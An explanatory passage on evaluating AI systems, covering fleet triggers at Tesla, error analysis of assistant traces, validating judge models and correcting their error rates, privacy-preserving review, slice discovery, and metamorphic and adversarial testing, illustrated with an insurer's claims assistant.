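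A trigger is a rule that saves or flags a recording when a stated condition occurs. Companies use triggers on text mainly to choose which recordings people read. With video, they also use them to choose which recordings to keep. The best-known use of triggers is in cars.

### Fleet triggers and shadow mode at Tesla, 2019 to 2021

According to an unofficial transcript, *post Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, told investors in April 2019 that random images from customers' cars mostly showed straight highways. A network trained on them, he said, could go wrong on a curving residential street. Tesla therefore collected images of particular situations from its fleet. For example, when the network reported a bicycle on a car's rear rack as a separate vehicle, engineers took a few such images, had the fleet return similar ones, labelled the car and bicycle in each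 as a single car, and retrained the network.

Karpathy described another case from the trigger to the release. Tesla wanted its driver-assistance system to notice as early as possible that a car in the next lane was about to cut in. The engineers had the fleet send a recording whenever a car moved from a neighbouring lane into the Tesla's own, rather than writing rules about turn signals. Because each recording showed how the manoeuvre ended, software could go back to an earlier moment and label it, for instance, as 1.3 seconds before a cut-in. The team collected about half a million labelled images this way, with no human labelling, and trained a network on them.

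The team then installed the network in customers' cars in shadow mode, where it made predictions but did not control the car. Software compared each prediction with what the other car did next. In one clip, the network predicted a cut-in because a car on the right was edging over the lane line, but the car stayed in its lane. False alarms and missed cut-ins both triggered an upload, and the new recordings went into the training data already labeled. The team could repeat the cycle until it was satisfied with the balance between the two kinds of error, and then let the network influence the driving. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) likewise dates the release to about three months before the talk.

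Triggers could themselves be trained models. Tesla's engineers noticed, partly from flickering in the boxes the system drew around signs, that it had trouble with partly hidden stop signs. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, they trained a detector for such signs on the images they had, sent it to the fleet, and got back tens of thousands of new examples.

By 2021 the fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Some responded when cameras disagreed with each other or with the radar, and others responded to situations such as tunnel entrances, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). The team developed the triggers over four months and went through seven rounds of collecting data and retraining. This produced about a million ten-second clips, or 1.5 petabytes of data, according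 to NVIDIA, which made the chips in Tesla's training computer.

Most of this comes from Tesla's own talks, and Karpathy gave no error rates for his 2019 examples. Triggers based on disagreement also miss cases where the cameras, the radar and both networks make the same mistake and the driver doesn't react. Whether a car cut in becomes clear within seconds, but the insurer's assistant may end its conversation with the widow without any sign that the reply was wrong, so somebody has to read the conversation.

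### Error analysis

Error analysis means reading traces, noting what went wrong and sorting the notes into kinds of failure. It comes from qualitative social research, where the note-taking is called open coding and the sorting is called axial coding. Husain and Shankar teach that it is the most important part of evaluating an AI product.

The insurer's expert would begin with a varied set of traces and write a free-form note on each problem, such as "asked widow to have husband confirm". If a trace contains several errors, she can note only the first, because it often causes the others. She doesn't yet look for causes, because that would slow her down and the company might decide not to fix the problem. Her notes include problems that aren't the model's fault. Husain and Shankar give the example of a support assistant that reports a shipment without a tracking link because it can't fetch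 one. They also advise against writing a detailed rubric first, since a reviewer busy checking its items can overlook everything else.

She then groups similar notes and counts each group. Suppose that in an early trial of the assistant, 100 random traces contain 22 failures. In 11 the claim number is missing, in 6 the assistant sent the wrong form, in 2 it answered in the wrong language, and the other 3 are all different. The company decides what to fix first by considering both how many failures are in each group and how serious each type of error is.

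Husain and Shankar advise reading until new traces neither reveal new kinds of failure nor change the existing ones. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of code repairs by AI agents, made this rule precise by stopping after two consecutive batches of 50 traces revealed no new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of kinds seen only once to predict how often new ones will appear, can also help decide when to stop. In the insurer's trial, three kinds appeared exactly once in 100 traces, so about three of the next 100 should show a kind not yet on the list, and the expert should keep reading.

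Their other rules of thumb are easy to apply:

- Grade each output as pass or fail, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4.
- Read at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and again after an incident or a major change.
- Between cycles, read 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly outliers.

Husain and Shankar spent 60 to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in the projects they worked on. They sell a course on the method.

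### How much of the reading a model can do

In 2025 Husain and Shankar advised people to review at least 100 traces and suggested using a language model mainly to group the reviewer's notes. They now advise gathering about 100 varied traces, annotating at least the first 30 without AI help, and then having an AI agent search the rest for similar failures, with the reviewer accepting or rejecting each suggestion. The agent comes in later because its early guesses could bias the reviewer, who might then miss failures that take product knowledge to spot.

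Husain and Shankar (2026) have turned this procedure into a tool, one of several sets of instructions for coding agents offered for download in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*. Under its instructions, ai-evals-course's *error-discovery* (2026), the agent studies the data, builds a page for reviewing it and selects a varied sample by clustering. Husain (2026) explains in *Automating Error Analysis* that as the reviewer writes notes, the agent updates the list of failure kinds and checks earlier records for each new kind. It then picks the next record based on the notes so far, a technique called active learning. Checking earlier records can spare the reviewer much of the regrading that criteria drift would otherwise require.

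*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), which studied why models do worse on text shown as an image, gave a model a larger role in describing errors. It sampled 1,000 errors and had GPT-5.2 write the first description of each, which produced 415 initial labels. People reviewed every change the model proposed, and an expert did the final grouping. But GPT-5.2 saw the correct answer alongside each wrong one, so it only needed to describe the difference. The insurer's assistant has no answer key, so a model that reads its traces has to decide whether anything went wrong.

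A person also needs to check the groups. Husain and Shankar warn that a model may group crashes after login with slow logins as "login issues". In the insurer's notes, it could file "asked widow to have husband confirm" with "asked for policy number twice" under "identity checks". The count would be correct, but the company would probably fix the repeated question and not the widow's problem.

### Failures that 100 traces will miss

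Error analysis finds common failures quickly, but 100 random traces have only an 18% chance of containing one of the insurer's bereavement failures. The stopping rule doesn't help, because a reader who sees nothing new in 100 traces has no reason to continue. By the rule of three, such a run is compatible with unseen kinds of failure in up to about 3% of conversations, or 600 a day. (Since the reader waits for a clean run to occur, even that bound is slightly too optimistic.)

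The usual reply is targeted sampling, which means selecting traces by a signal that tends to accompany the failure. One hundred conversations about deceased policyholders contain about 40 failures, enough to see that the problem is nearly always the request for the husband's confirmation. But it seems the insurer would already have to know that failures are common in these conversations to choose them, and the sampling is meant to discover that.

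The insurer has several ways to find out. The list of situations from the planning stage may already include a relative writing about a death. A single complaint is enough to start a search for similar conversations. The insurer can also use Tesla's method of working backwards from a later event. When its records show that a policyholder has died, software can retrieve every conversation about that policy since the date of death, including those that a search for words like "died" would miss because the widow wrote only "my husband's policy". The same approach works for other events that reveal an earlier mistake, such as a reversed payment or a second call about the same claim.

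None of this helps with a failure that nobody has imagined, that no later event reveals and that customers don't report. Reading random traces will eventually find it, but at 20 traces a week, a failure that affects 0.2% of conversations takes 25 weeks on average to appear. By then the assistant has mishandled about 7,000 conversations. Software that groups inputs by the model's errors can shorten the search, but it first needs labels showing which outputs were wrong.

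A targeted sample also gives the wrong overall rate unless the company weights it by the slice's share of the traffic.

### Judge models and their validation

Once the company has defined a failure clearly by reading traces, it will want to count that failure in the traces nobody reads. If an exact rule can detect the failure, ordinary code is cheaper and needs no human labels. Code can check, for example, that the assistant opened the right policy. Deciding whether a reply asked a dead man for his confirmation takes some judgement, so developers use a judge model, a language model instructed to decide whether an output shows a defined failure.

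Husain and Shankar recommend a separate judge for each kind of failure, with a pass-or-fail answer and only the parts of the trace that it needs. Before relying on it, the company should compare its answers with an expert's labels on 100 to 200 examples. They suggest dividing these into three sets:

- 10 to 20% for training, which can appear in the judge's instructions as examples;
- 40 to 45% for development, on which the developer studies disagreements and improves the instructions;
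- 40 to 45% for a single final test.

The judge needs a separate test because each change made in response to the development examples fits the judge more closely to those examples. Where possible, the development and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 passing and 30 to 50 failing examples. To find 100 failing examples in all, the insurer's expert would have to read about 50,000 randomly chosen conversations, but only about 250 from the bereavement slice.

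The judge's true positive rate is the share of actual failures that it flags, and its true negative rate is the share of good outputs that it passes. Simple agreement with the expert would be a misleading measure, because a judge that passed every conversation would agree 99.8% of the time while catching no failures.

The expert's labels can be wrong too. In the study of code repairs, two raters independently decided whether 35 reported flaws were real, partly real or false alarms. They gave the same answer on 28. Researchers often correct such a figure for chance with Cohen's kappa,

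κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here observed agreement was 0.80 and chance agreement was about 0.45, so κ was about 0.63. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater used each answer. If people differ this much, some of a judge's apparent errors are disagreements about the definition. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) reports that studying a model's errors at scale led researchers to tighten the rules for human labelling and correct some human labels. A company that does this should label a new test set, because the old one has influenced the definition.

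### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

Suppose the insurer's judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good conversations. At a failure rate of 0.2%, one day of 20,000 conversations looks like this:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed conversations | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Good conversations | 599 | 19,361 | 19,960 |
| Total | 635 | 19,365 | 20,000 |

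Only 36 of the 635 flagged conversations, about 6%, are real failures. If the company reports the share of conversations flagged as its failure rate, the figure will be 3.2%, about 16 times the true rate. Good conversations outnumber failed ones by 499 to 1, so even a judge that looks accurate by most standards, with a small false-alarm rate, produces far more false flags than real ones.

The company can correct the rate if it knows how often the judge errs. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures the judge catches and a the share of good conversations it wrongly flags. The share of conversations it flags, q, is then

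q = p · s + (1 − p) · a

and solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (s − a)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With q = 0.03174, s = 0.90 and a = 0.03, it gives the correct value of 0.002.

The company has only an estimate of a, which is a serious problem when failures are rare. A test set with 50 good conversations contains 1.5 false alarms on average. If the expert finds one, the estimate of a is 2% and the corrected failure rate is 1.3%, more than six times too high. If she finds two, the estimate is 4% and the corrected rate is negative. She would have to label about 150,000 good conversations to reduce the standard error from estimating a to a quarter of the true failure rate.

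Within the bereavement slice, the same judge works well, provided its error rates are the same there. It flags 37.8% of the conversations, and 95% of the flags are real failures. Estimating the false-positive rate a as 2% or 4% changes the corrected rate only slightly, to 40.7% or 39.3%. Across all traffic, the judge is more useful to the insurer if people check its flags. A random 200 flagged conversations contain about 11 real failures, while 200 conversations drawn from all traffic would probably contain none. Checking all 635 flags would confirm 36 failures, and dividing by the 90% catch rate s gives the correct total of 40 without using a. This still requires a good estimate of s, and a judge tested only on bereavement failures may catch a much smaller share of failures of a kind the expert hasn't seen.

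### When people may not read the conversations

The methods so far work only if the company is allowed to read its traces. Claims conversations contain medical details, bank accounts and family disputes, and a software supplier may have no right to read its customers' records. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its privacy controls had made some faults harder to find because engineers could not freely examine users' conversations.

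Husain and Shankar think nothing fully replaces real conversations. They would first look for conversations the company is allowed to read, such as those of customers who consent or of test users. Otherwise, people who already have access can review conversations as part of their work. For instance, a clinician who corrects a fact in a draft report also labels an error. The next option is to remove personal details before storing conversations, although the software that does this misses some and can delete the detail that caused the failure. They would use invented conversations only as a last resort, because these can't show how common a failure is.

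Another approach is to let software read every conversation and show people only descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic published such a method, Clio, in December 2024. A model, instructed to leave out identifying details, extracts attributes from each conversation, such as a short summary of what the user wanted. The software converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for summaries that have similar meanings. It then uses these lists to group the summaries. A model writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into broader ones. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or users, and a final automatic check looks for any remaining private information. Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that its safety filters missed and harmless conversations that they wrongly flagged.

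An insurer could use the same design to ask what the customer had to repeat or correct, which indicates a failure more directly than the topic does. The bereavement slice, with 100 conversations a day, would easily be large enough to appear, but a slice with one conversation a month probably wouldn't, because the minimum size that protects individuals also removes the rarest cases. Summaries can also hide a failure, for example if a model reduces the widow's conversation to "customer asks about a life-insurance payout" and it is grouped with thousands of ordinary ones.

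Clio's protection depends on a model following its instructions. Urania, a method that Google researchers published in 2025, uses differential privacy instead. In the simplest form of that guarantee, adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, a failure that happened in one conversation is at most 2.7 times as likely to appear in the results as it would be without that conversation. A company that adopts such a guarantee can still learn about frequent failures, but for single cases it has to rely on customers who complain and agree to let someone read the conversation.

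## Finding groups of inputs on which a model does badly

Error analysis produces a set of runs that a person, or a tested judge model, has marked right or wrong. Someone reading the runs may notice that several of the failures involve a death in the family. With thousands of runs and dozens of properties to compare, software can search for such patterns more thoroughly than a person can. Researchers call this slice discovery. The software takes the inputs and the marks and returns groups of inputs on which the model fails unusually often.

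Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state the problem formally. Written in terms of loss, a model is weak on a slice S if

E[loss | in S] > E[loss | not in S] + ε

where E stands for the average over inputs and ε is a margin that the developer chooses. People must also be able to describe the slice. Without that requirement, the problem has a useless solution, namely the set of all failed runs. Its failure rate is 100%, but it doesn't help anyone predict which input will fail next.

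An average score hides weak slices because each slice counts only in proportion to its share of the inputs. Average-loss training neglects them for the same reason. The insurer's bereavement slice, for example, adds only 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

### Searching the columns of a table

The simplest case is data in a table, where a slice is a combination of conditions such as "country = Germany and age = 20 to 30". Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a program called Slice Finder that searches these combinations. It compares each slice with all the remaining data and calculates an effect size,

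φ = √2 · (L_S − L_rest) / √(σ_S² + σ_rest²)

where L_S and L_rest are the average losses in the slice and in the remaining data, and the σ² terms are the variances of the individual losses in the two groups. An effect size of 1 means that the groups differ by about one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If a failed conversation counts as 1 and a good one as 0, the insurer's slice has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the rest has none, which gives φ ≈ 1.15.

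A large effect in a handful of examples may be luck, so Slice Finder also applies Welch's t-test, which suits groups of unequal size and variance:

t = (L_S − L_rest) / √(σ_S²/n_S + σ_rest²/n_rest)

In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, about five concern a deceased policyholder. If two of those five fail and all the other conversations go well, t is about 1.6, which is too low to be significant with so few examples. If 40 of 100 such conversations fail, t is about 8. The effect size is similar in both cases, but only the larger sample gives strong evidence that the difference isn't due to chance.

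Testing many slices also produces false alarms. A table with ten columns of ten values each has 124,600 combinations of up to three conditions. If the model did equally well on every group and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 6,200 combinations would look weak. Slice Finder limits this with α-investing, which starts with a small allowance for error and increases it after each significant result. Slice Finder uses the whole allowance on each test, on the assumption that many of the real discoveries come early. Because early discoveries increase the allowance for later tests, it tests slices with the fewest conditions first and, among those with the same number of conditions, larger slices before smaller ones. It adds further conditions only to slices that haven't already qualified as weak.

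Chung and colleagues illustrate the measures with a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The loss is log loss, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.693 for a prediction of even odds.

| Group | People | Average loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
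| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The model does steadily worse as education rises from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate, although its overall loss of 0.35 looks acceptable. Its loss is higher for people in professional occupations than for men, but the effect size is smaller because each group is compared with everyone outside it. The loss is 0.22 for women, who are the comparison group for men, and about 0.33 for people outside professional occupations.

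The top five slices from the full search were married people (14,065 people, with an effect size of 0.58), husbands, wives, people with capital gains of exactly $3,103 (94 people), and people with capital gains of exactly $4,386 (67 people). There are about as many husbands and wives combined as married people in the first slice, so the second and third slices add little to it. All five are easy to read, but a developer would still have to work out why the model does badly on married people. Slice Finder lists larger slices first, so a rare one appears near the top only if few larger ones qualify.

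SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm published in 2021, made the search exact and much faster. It scores each slice on its average error and size. Adding a condition to a slice cannot increase its size or total error, so the program can calculate the best score that any narrower version could reach. If that score cannot beat the slices already found, the program skips all the narrower versions without losing any of the top results.

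Both programs can find a slice only if the data has a column for the property that defines it. Either one could find the bereavement slice if the insurer's records contain a date of death, but not if the widow writes before anyone has recorded the death, because that information is then only in the text of her message.

### Groups in images and text

The same difficulty arises with medical images. Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Hospital records may have no column for chest drains. Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, searches for such slices in three steps.

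First, it uses models such as CLIP to convert each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. CLIP places images and written phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog".

It then sorts the inputs into clusters by their embeddings, their correct labels and the model's predictions. Including the labels and predictions favours clusters in which the model makes the same kind of error, such as missing a collapsed lung. Ordinary clustering would group all X-rays without drains, whether or not the model was right about them. A setting controls how much errors count relative to similarity. Too little weight on errors gives clusters that are easy to describe but on which the model does not do badly, while too much gives clusters containing many errors with little in common.

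Finally, Domino names each cluster. It averages the cluster's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. The subtraction keeps Domino from naming a cluster of bird photographs "birds" when the sky distinguishes them from other bird photographs.

Domino was tested on 1,235 settings built from photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, each with a known weakness: a subgroup that was rare in training, a label correlated with something irrelevant, or labels that were often wrong in one subgroup. Domino found the known slice in 36% of the settings, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. In the photographs, the first name it suggested was right for 35% of the rare slices and 41% of the correlated ones. On correlated slices, however, sorting examples by correct label and prediction alone worked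 better than Domino's clustering.

Domino needs only the model's predictions, so a company can apply it to a model that runs on a supplier's servers. InfEmbed, published by Wang, Adebayo and colleagues in 2023, also needs the model's weights and training data, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, to group inputs whose predictions depended on similar training examples. The groups can point to faulty training data.

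### Testing whether people can use the results

A benchmark of known slices can't show whether a developer who looks at a cluster will draw the right conclusion. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who had graduate coursework or work experience in machine learning or a related field. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the study covered airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

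The researchers compared Domino with PlaneSpot, a similar method that clusters examples by the tested model's internal activity and its confidence. As a baseline, they drew random sets of photographs in which the model had missed the object. Each of the three methods supplied four slices for each of the five objects, 60 in all. Every participant saw 12 slices, four from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, participants looked at 20 photographs with the model's errors marked and wrote a hypothesis describing the group on which the model seemed to do badly. They then selected the photographs that fitted the hypothesis and rated how hard it was to write. Three people described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

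The researchers then checked the hypotheses. For each one, they used CLIP to find photographs resembling the description and kept up to 40 that actually matched it. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same object. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the matching photographs. They excluded 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matches.

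| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Matching photographs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly beat the baseline. PlaneSpot's advantage over the baseline could easily be due to chance. The four researchers had helped to create PlaneSpot, which makes this unfavorable result somewhat more credible. Participants found the slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors, but about half of their descriptions of PlaneSpot's slices were wrong.

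Participants' hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when a slice was convincing. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the participant's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of these slices, such as one showing broccoli on pizza, and for 30% each gave a different description.

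Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods mislead people because they look for clusters with many errors. Such a method can pick out mainly the failures from an ordinary group. Suppose that an assistant fails in 2% of conversations, whoever the user is, and that 2,000 of its conversations are with brokers. About 40 of those fail, and a clustering program could return 20 of the 40 as a slice. Every conversation in the slice would come from a broker, but the company would be wrong to conclude that the assistant has a problem with brokers, because the slice leaves out the roughly 1,960 broker conversations that succeeded.

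This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it directly. The percentages also depend on how the researchers collected matching photographs. Across three collection methods, the share of correct hypotheses ranged from 53% to 89% for Domino and from 20% to 48% for the baseline, although Domino always came first and the baseline last. The study was small, and its participants had no special knowledge of the photographs. A claims handler looking at claims conversations might recognise a real pattern more often.

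### Collecting the inputs that match a description

A developer can guard against this error by testing a description: gathering all the inputs that fit it, including those the model handled well, and calculating the failure rate. Zeno, an interface that Cabrera and colleagues published in 2023, supports this by letting a developer define a slice with a filter, see the model's score on it, and compare several models on the same slice.

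Writing the filter is the hard part. Developers often suspect that a model's failures depend on what the text means, but they mostly test properties that are easy to check. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, examined the 20 most popular text projects on Zeno's public platform and found 17 kinds of slice. Nearly all used labels that came with the data, such as language or subject, or properties that a short program could calculate, such as text length.

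A keyword search is a poor substitute. In a set of hotel reviews, only 6% of the reviews that discussed the hotel's location contained the word "location". After reading 30% of the relevant reviews and adding terms such as "walk" and "close to", the researchers still found only 65% of them. The insurer would have the same trouble with a search for "died".

Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer, which uses a language model to do the filtering. A developer who wants to check whether an abusive-comment detector wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims can supply the phrase "Muslim". SemSlicer turns the phrase into a yes-or-no question, selects eight varied texts from the dataset, and has a strong model (GPT-4 in the study) answer the question for each. A smaller and cheaper model then answers it for every text in the dataset, using those eight answers as examples. The texts that get a "yes"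 form the slice, including some that mention Turkey or Saudi Arabia but contain neither "Muslim" nor "Islam".

The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members they already knew. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of selected texts that belong in the slice with the share of the slice's texts that the software selects. The best automatic version averaged 71.6%, and having a person improve the question raised the average to 75.9%. Some slices scored much lower, such as 30% for comments about men. Errors in the reference labels partly explain the low scores. The researchers checked 40 apparent false matches and judged that 24 did belong. Filtering 6,000 comments cost about $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for human labellers.

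Seven of the 26 slices had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole. Despite its imperfect filtering, SemSlicer identified all seven, with one false alarm. This partly addresses the problem that Johnson and colleagues found, because SemSlicer selects inputs by their meaning and not by whether the model failed on them. But the researchers had already named the slices, so the test didn't measure whether people can think of the right descriptions. SemSlicer leaves that step to them or to a method such as Domino.

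A developer may also revise the description after seeing the matches. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained words such as "she". The researcher then realised they were actually interested in imbalances of power, and SemSlicer produced new slices in seven minutes. The criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed in people grading outputs therefore also affects how people define slices.

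### Making the groups more compact

More recent work has tried to improve the clusters themselves. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, begin by linking each input to the inputs with the most similar embeddings. A slice is compact if its members have many links to one another. The algorithm gives each input i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

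Σ w_i · l_i + λ · Σ w_i · w_j · q_ij

Here l_i is the model's loss on input i, q_ij is 1 if input j is one of the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much compactness counts. The first sum favours inputs on which the model did badly, and the second favours inputs that resemble each other. The inputs with the highest weights form the slice, and a limit on the total weight keeps it small.

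Yu and colleagues compared the new algorithm with Domino on 886 settings from Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark. They measured what share of the ten most typical members of each discovered slice belonged to the known subgroup. The average was 61% with the new algorithm and 53% with Domino for rare subgroups, and 47% and 36% for correlated ones. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the slice that the new algorithm found among blond people consisted of men. The tested model recognised the hair colour in 34% of these pictures, compared with 76% for all blond people.

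The algorithm also works on text. The researchers applied it to a model that detects abusive comments, and it selected a group of abusive comments. The model caught only 25% of this group, compared with 61% of all abusive comments. ChatGPT wrote a description after comparing ten comments from the group with ten others, and the researchers checked it. They concluded that the model tends to miss abuse in comments that are positive about minorities.

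That conclusion may be right, but the 25% is the model's accuracy on comments that the algorithm selected partly because the model had failed on similar ones. Its accuracy on all abusive comments that speak well of minorities could be different. Caution is also warranted because Johnson and colleagues found that people who saw more uniform slices didn't form better hypotheses. A formula that rewards both high loss and similarity can still pick out the failures in an ordinary group.

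### Applying this to a language model

Domino and PlaneSpot require predictions from a fixed list, such as "collapsed lung" or "normal", so they don't suit an assistant's written replies. Yu and colleagues' algorithm needs only a loss for each input, so the insurer could use a reviewer's pass-or-fail mark as the loss. A language model could then suggest descriptions of the resulting groups. Given what Johnson and colleagues found, the insurer should ask for several descriptions of each group and test them all.

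Suppose an insurer has a language model check a day's 20,000 conversations against one description, "the policyholder has died". The model correctly selects 90 of the 100 conversations that belong and wrongly selects 3% of the other 19,900, or 597. Only 13% of the 687 selected conversations are about a deceased policyholder, but 36 of the 687 are failures, a rate of 5.2%, which is about 26 times the overall rate of 0.2%. False matches reduce the gap between the group's failure rate and the overall rate, but here the true gap is large enough to remain obvious.

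The insurer can grade a random 200 of the 687 conversations, which will include about ten failures. The reviewer can also discard false matches as she grades. About 26 of the 200 really concern a deceased policyholder, and ten failures among those 26 give a rate of about 40%, close to the true figure. She should use conversations from a different day than the ones the software clustered, because the clustering introduced a bias towards failures.

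A group with only one conversation a month is too rare for this, and the insurer has to write test conversations for it.

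## Writing and generating test inputs that expose failures

Suppose that about once a month, the insurer receives a claim about a policyholder who died abroad. An employee can write 50 similar messages in an afternoon, and a language model can write thousands. Deciding how the assistant should reply to each one takes much longer, because the documents the family must send depend on the country, the policy and the cause of death, and working out the right answer requires someone with legal knowledge. Software engineers call a source of right answers a test oracle, and a generated input usually comes without one.

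### Comparing two outputs

Metamorphic testing, which software engineers developed in the late 1990s, checks a relation between two outputs instead. The tester takes an input x, applies a change T whose effect on the right answer is known, and compares the outputs f(x) and f(T(x)). For example, the insurer can send the assistant a message from a widow whose husband died in Portugal, then the same message from a widower whose wife died there. The two lists of required documents should match. If only one list includes the death certificate, the tester can tell that at least one reply is wrong without knowing Portuguese law. Other changes should move the answer in a known direction. For instance, raising the sum insured should never lower the payout.

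Two matching outputs can both be wrong. Random sampling also complicates the comparison. Suppose the assistant asks for the dead person's confirmation with probability 0.4, whether a widow or a widower is writing. Two runs will then differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). A difference shows that one reply is wrong, but not that changing the widow to a widower caused the error. In another 16% of pairs, both replies contain the mistake and the test passes. The tester should therefore run each version many times and compare the failure rates.

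Differential testing gives the same input to two systems built for the same task. The 2018 survey *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* calls it a pseudo-oracle because a disagreement shows that at least one system is wrong, but not which one.

### Searching for disagreement

*DeepXplore* (2017) turned differential testing into an automatic search. It takes several neural networks trained for the same task and an input that they all classify alike, then changes the input in small steps until one network disagrees. Because a neural network is a differentiable function, software can calculate how each small change to a pixel would affect the output. At each step, DeepXplore changes the image in the direction that increases

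Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Here c is the class the networks first agreed on, and F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives it. The sum covers every network except j, so the search keeps their probabilities for c high while it pushes network j towards a different answer. The last term is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet, and the two λ values weight the second and third terms. Developers can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting or a partly covered lens.

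The last term raises neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests have activated at least once. Engineers measure conventional tests similarly, by how much of the program's code the tests run. DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% higher coverage on average than the same number of randomly picked inputs. But coverage is an indirect measure, because a neuron that causes no error in one test may contribute to an error in combination with other neurons. Networks trained on similar data can also share a shortcut and give the same wrong answer.

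The insurer can't calculate these gradients for a model that runs on a supplier's servers. It can still send the same test messages to two suppliers' models and have the expert read only the cases where the replies conflict.

### Testing one ability at a time

For language, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method that starts from a grid. Its rows are abilities that a system needs, such as handling negation or names, and its columns are three types of test. The insurer could use them like this:

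- A minimum functionality test checks simple examples with known answers. "My husband died on Monday" should always start the bereavement procedure.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as a different surname or a typing error.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the output in a particular way. Adding "he died in March" to a question about a husband's policy should remove any request for his confirmation.

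The second and third types are metamorphic tests. CheckList also generates examples from templates. A template with eight relatives, twelve ways of mentioning a death and ten requests yields 960 messages.

Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test Microsoft, Google and Amazon's commercial services for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping one place name for another changed the classification in about 7 to 21% of cases, depending on the service. When a sentence set up a negative expectation and denied it at the end, as in "I expected the food to be terrible, but it wasn't", the services failed on 90 to 100% of the examples. These rates apply to the template sentences, not to what customers write, but a failure rate near 100% on such plain English suggests that the services almost entirely lacked the ability to handle this kind of negation.

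The researchers also studied whether CheckList helps testers. The team responsible for one commercial sentiment service had already tested it extensively, but found new bugs worth fixing when they used CheckList. In a second study, with 18 participants, those who had CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs, so they also found more bugs per test.

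### People who write against the current model

Testers can use a model's replies to decide what to try next. *Dynabench* (2021) is an online platform where people write an input, immediately see how the current model responds, and try again until it gives an answer they think is wrong. Other people can then check that the model, and not the writer, was wrong.

Writing inputs that make a model fail takes more work as models improve. In Adversarial NLI, an earlier project, people wrote statements to fool models that judged whether each statement followed from a given text. In the later rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a verified error. In a similar project on reading comprehension, writers took longer to produce each valid example against a stronger model, and people also did worse on the resulting questions.

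The collected examples are also biased. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that they depend on the model people were attacking, may overweight rare events, and may concentrate on a few weaknesses that writers happened to notice. They are therefore poorly suited to calculating an average score, but a developer looking for edge-case failures wants to find those rare events. A more practical problem is that a test set written against last year's model may miss the weaknesses of this year's.

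### A language model that proposes tests

In AdaTest, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg published in 2022, a language model writes most of the test inputs. The tester starts with a topic and a few examples, and the language model proposes similar ones. AdaTest runs them on the system under test and shows the likely failures first. The tester keeps the real failures, and the language model uses them as examples for its next proposals. According to the 2024 survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs.

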